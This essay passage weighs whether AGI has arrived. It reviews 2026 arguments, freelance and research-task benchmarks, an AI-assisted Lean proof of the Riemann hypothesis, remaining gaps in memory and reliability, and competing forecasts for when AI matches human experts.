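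In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) goes further, arguing that we already know language models work by statistical prediction of text, and that this explains their behaviour without intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain. No physical system could meet this standard, not even a brain that neuroscientists fully understood. "Prediction" also describes what a network is trained to do but doesn't explain how it does it. Yang and colleagues had to look inside Llama to find the steps it uses to continue a pattern.

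Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. It would be awkward to cite Hofstadter in support of Salvaggio, because Hofstadter never thought that being made of silicon would prevent a machine from having a mind.

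Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, disputes the evidence that AGI has arrived. Benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, and success on them doesn't entail general intelligence. Sometimes it doesn't even show that a system has the ability being tested. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell gives the example of an AI system that did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer when researchers withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

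This is the most damaging objection, because it accepts Chen and colleagues' definition. The cognitive tasks that almost every human can do include learning a new job over several weeks and remembering it the next year. Winning an olympiad medal doesn't show that an AI can do this. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders expect instant learning from AI, which nobody expects of a person. They are right, but people do expect one another to remember what they learn.

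### Is there one gap to measure?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think the question of how far AI has to go is badly posed, because it assumes that every intelligent being can be ranked on a single scale, with chess programs near the bottom, people further up and superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. One model of general intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give it a very different score. The two measures that disagree about movement and touch are an example.

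They also ask why humans should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell. People can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or sense electrical fields in water, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Human intelligence is "familiar" to us, while AI has a "strange" kind that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes hardly any person would make, sometimes in the same field.

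Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but an image classifier mislabels it. Sceptics have taken such failures as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people too, and that a system built so differently from a brain should be expected to fail in different places. That difference also counts against enthusiasts, because a high IQ score may go along with other abilities in people, but there is little reason to assume that it does in a machine.

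Their argument rules out a single objective number for the gap, but not every comparison. If a machine came to outperform people at everything people care about, the gap would have closed however those abilities were weighted. Until then, we can still compare machines with people on particular abilities, or for a particular use, where the user's needs determine the weights. A company that needs its accounts done, for example, would give echolocation no weight.

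Emily Bender (2026), a linguist and longtime critic of the AI industry, rejects the notion of AI itself in *Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in the 1950s for a grant proposal that covered everything from programming languages to artificial neurons, and people now apply it to systems that fold proteins, recommend films or match faces. Bender writes that these are separate systems, each built for its purpose, and that the shared name makes them seem like a single thing that can do all these tasks and therefore learn flexibly. She considers it misguided to search for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do, and notes that researchers have often treated a very large dataset as if it were proof of generality.

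This is a good reason not to credit a chatbot with a protein program's successes, but it is a weaker objection to the chatbots themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays chess at the level of a strong amateur, explains its moves and can also discuss poetry, and its developers did not build it by combining a chess program with a poetry program. Bender's description therefore fits Deep Blue but not Gemini. Whether Gemini is "intelligent" may depend on the definition, but it has a wide range of abilities.

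### Freelance projects and research tasks

Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers look for someone who is good at the job rather than hiring at random. A Google DeepMind framework therefore compares AI with skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent AGI" would match the median skilled person, and "expert AGI" the top tenth. The 2025 version put existing systems one level below competent.

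*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) sets a similar standard for paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that professionals had already completed. The score is the share of projects in which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The Chinese news site DoNews (2026) reports that the projects include architecture, graphic design, animation and computer-aided design, and that the judges don't know who did the work.

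When the index appeared, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026 the highest score was 16.1 percent, with clear improvement in jewellery design and architectural drawings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Astra had scored 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it equalled the professional's work on only about a fifth of these projects, while clients had accepted the professional's work on all of them. Being able to solve unfamiliar puzzles evidently doesn't bring every other ability with it. But a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year is very hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only improves on tests its makers have prepared for, because the projects come from many fields and end in a product that someone would have to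 want.

Mitchell warns against assuming that AI can do a job because it can do tasks from that job. She reminded Quanta's listeners that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training as radiologists because AI would take the work within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI systems beat doctors on benchmarks for reading scans. The job is more open-ended than a series of well-defined tasks. The Remote Labor Index partly meets this objection because it uses whole projects, but a freelance project comes with a written brief, in which someone else has already decided what needs doing.

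OpenAI's researchers also give agents work that is less neatly defined. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25 percent of the time when they wrote code for serving models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on agents.

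These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure what share of research AI could do. They may understate the improvement if researchers who trust the agents more now give them harder tasks. But a project consists of many tasks that depend on each other. An agent with a 46 percent chance of completing each task would complete four in a row less than 5 percent of the time, unless somebody corrected it along the way.

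Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. People also still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's staff have largely kept the job of working out what the problem is, which Hofstadter's driver on the way to Chicago had to do for himself.

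### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and implies that the number of primes below any limit stays very close to a known estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

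Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann Hypothesis, but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So a person picked the problem and set the direction, and Claude then moved ahead faster than an expert could follow. This does not show how far Claude would have got without Alpöge, but mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years before Claude worked on it.

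Four months earlier, Mitchell and the mathematician Steven Strogatz, Quanta's host, had discussed what successes like this would mean. An AI had just solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem by joining two areas of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell agreed that this was creative. It reminded her of a program by Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and left a human to pick out the interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system had taken and how it had recognized the right one. Lean can help with recognizing a correct proof, because it rejects any step that doesn't follow, but not with choosing which theorems are worth proving.

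Mitchell also asked whether mathematics might turn out like chess, where Deep Blue's victory led to little in other fields. She quoted an old saying in AI that easy things are hard and hard things are easy. The comparison was reasonable, but Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also do freelance design work. Their success in mathematics is therefore better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's success in chess was, even though mathematics has unusually clear standards.

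The proof also casts doubt on the order of Chen and colleagues' tiers. It belongs in the highest tier, which they thought AI had not reached in February. But in the same month the best model failed to match a professional on most freelance projects, which require the practical and creative competence of the tier below. The order may be right for people, but a strange intelligence can reach the highest tier before it masters the one below.

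### Memory, reliability and physical skill

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from its work as an employee would. This is a serious limitation under Hofstadter's theory, in which concepts grow with each new use.

Developers get around this by giving models very long inputs or letting them save notes and search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", which use a strength to compensate for a weakness. They argue that long inputs require a lot of computation and won't be enough for work that builds on weeks of experience, and they suggest adding a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Notes help, but they lose information. Even in a short game, GPT-6.2's score on ARC-AGI-3 fell from 100 to 70 percent when it could keep only its notes.

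David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compared this with Korsakoff's syndrome, which leaves people unable to form new memories. He doubted that such deficits make anyone less than generally intelligent. That is a fair point about the word "intelligent", but someone with severe amnesia would struggle in almost any job, so the weakness matters a great deal for the claim that AI can do what people do.

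Reliability has improved less evenly than ability. Mitchell told Quanta that chatbots write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it. In The Yale Review, she explains why this makes AI hard to trust. We can usually guess from one of a person's skills what else they will be good at, but AI's abilities are "jagged", with failures right next to successes. Models also still do poorly at identifying their own limits. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

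Chen and colleagues point out that people also make mistakes and confidently assert false memories. But one commenter on Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions lie outside their expertise. Colleagues can then check the professor's answers to those questions and rely on the others. When a model fails unpredictably, someone has to check all of its answers, which uses up much of the time it saves.

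It is less clear how much physical skill counts toward general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list manual dexterity among the things that ordinary people do effortlessly and AI does badly. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The models are therefore not confined to text, although designing a device takes different skills from soldering one.

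Some researchers think the lack of a body also limits thought. Mitchell mentioned a book by George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez that traces mathematical ideas to bodily experience, and Strogatz replied that this might be mathematicians' "only hope". The Riemann proof shows that an AI without a body can do mathematics of the highest order, at least with human help. The AI may have inherited embodied ideas from human writing, just as EMI may have inherited Chopin's feelings. Hawking is a poor counterexample, because he grew up with a working body and learned about the world through it. Physical tasks such as fitting a pipe require a body, wherever ideas come from.

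### Two exaggerations

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote of GPT-6 Astra that "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester agrees that the claim sounded like marketing. Forrester also criticizes Marcus, who is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, for then turning to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

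Huang was wrong by any demanding standard. The model he was praising matched professionals on about a fifth of freelance projects. Fable 5.2 has since doubled that share, but it still falls short on most projects, and it can't learn a job the way a new employee does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tests new models, called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Mowshowitz himself finds it no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. "Jagged AGI" is accurate if "jagged" means having large gaps in ability, but general intelligence was supposed to mean not having such gaps.

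Saying that the gap is as wide as ever is a worse mistake. In 2022 the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence. Current models also train on images and on problems with checkable answers, so their progress doesn't strictly refute this. But anyone who took it to mean that language models would stay narrow was wrong, because the models have since learned to play unfamiliar games, completed professional design projects and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. It is still reasonable to deny that these systems are intelligent in the human sense, but not to predict on that basis that they will fail at the next task, because such predictions have been wrong too often.

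The remaining gap is also different in kind from the one Hofstadter described. He thought machines could master narrow skills without the breadth that fluidity gives people. Current models have that breadth, but they cannot perform reliably across all of it or build on what they did the week before.

### When might it close?

In November 2026 two well-informed observers gave very different forecasts. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher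 Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that rapidly self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040.

They are forecasting different events, since matching the best experts is a lower bar than automating all work, which includes physical jobs. Someone could consistently expect the first by 2030 and the second by 2040. But they do seem to disagree about how well AI's performance in mathematics predicts its performance in other work. In mathematics, a computer can immediately check whether a model's step is valid. Software for serving models can also be tested, yet OpenAI's agents failed to build it three times out of four. In other work, such as running a department, it may take a year to find out whether a decision was good, and by then the model that made it will have no memory of why.

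Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 both fall between 2028 and 2043, the years that Hofstadter's guesses in 2023 pointed to.
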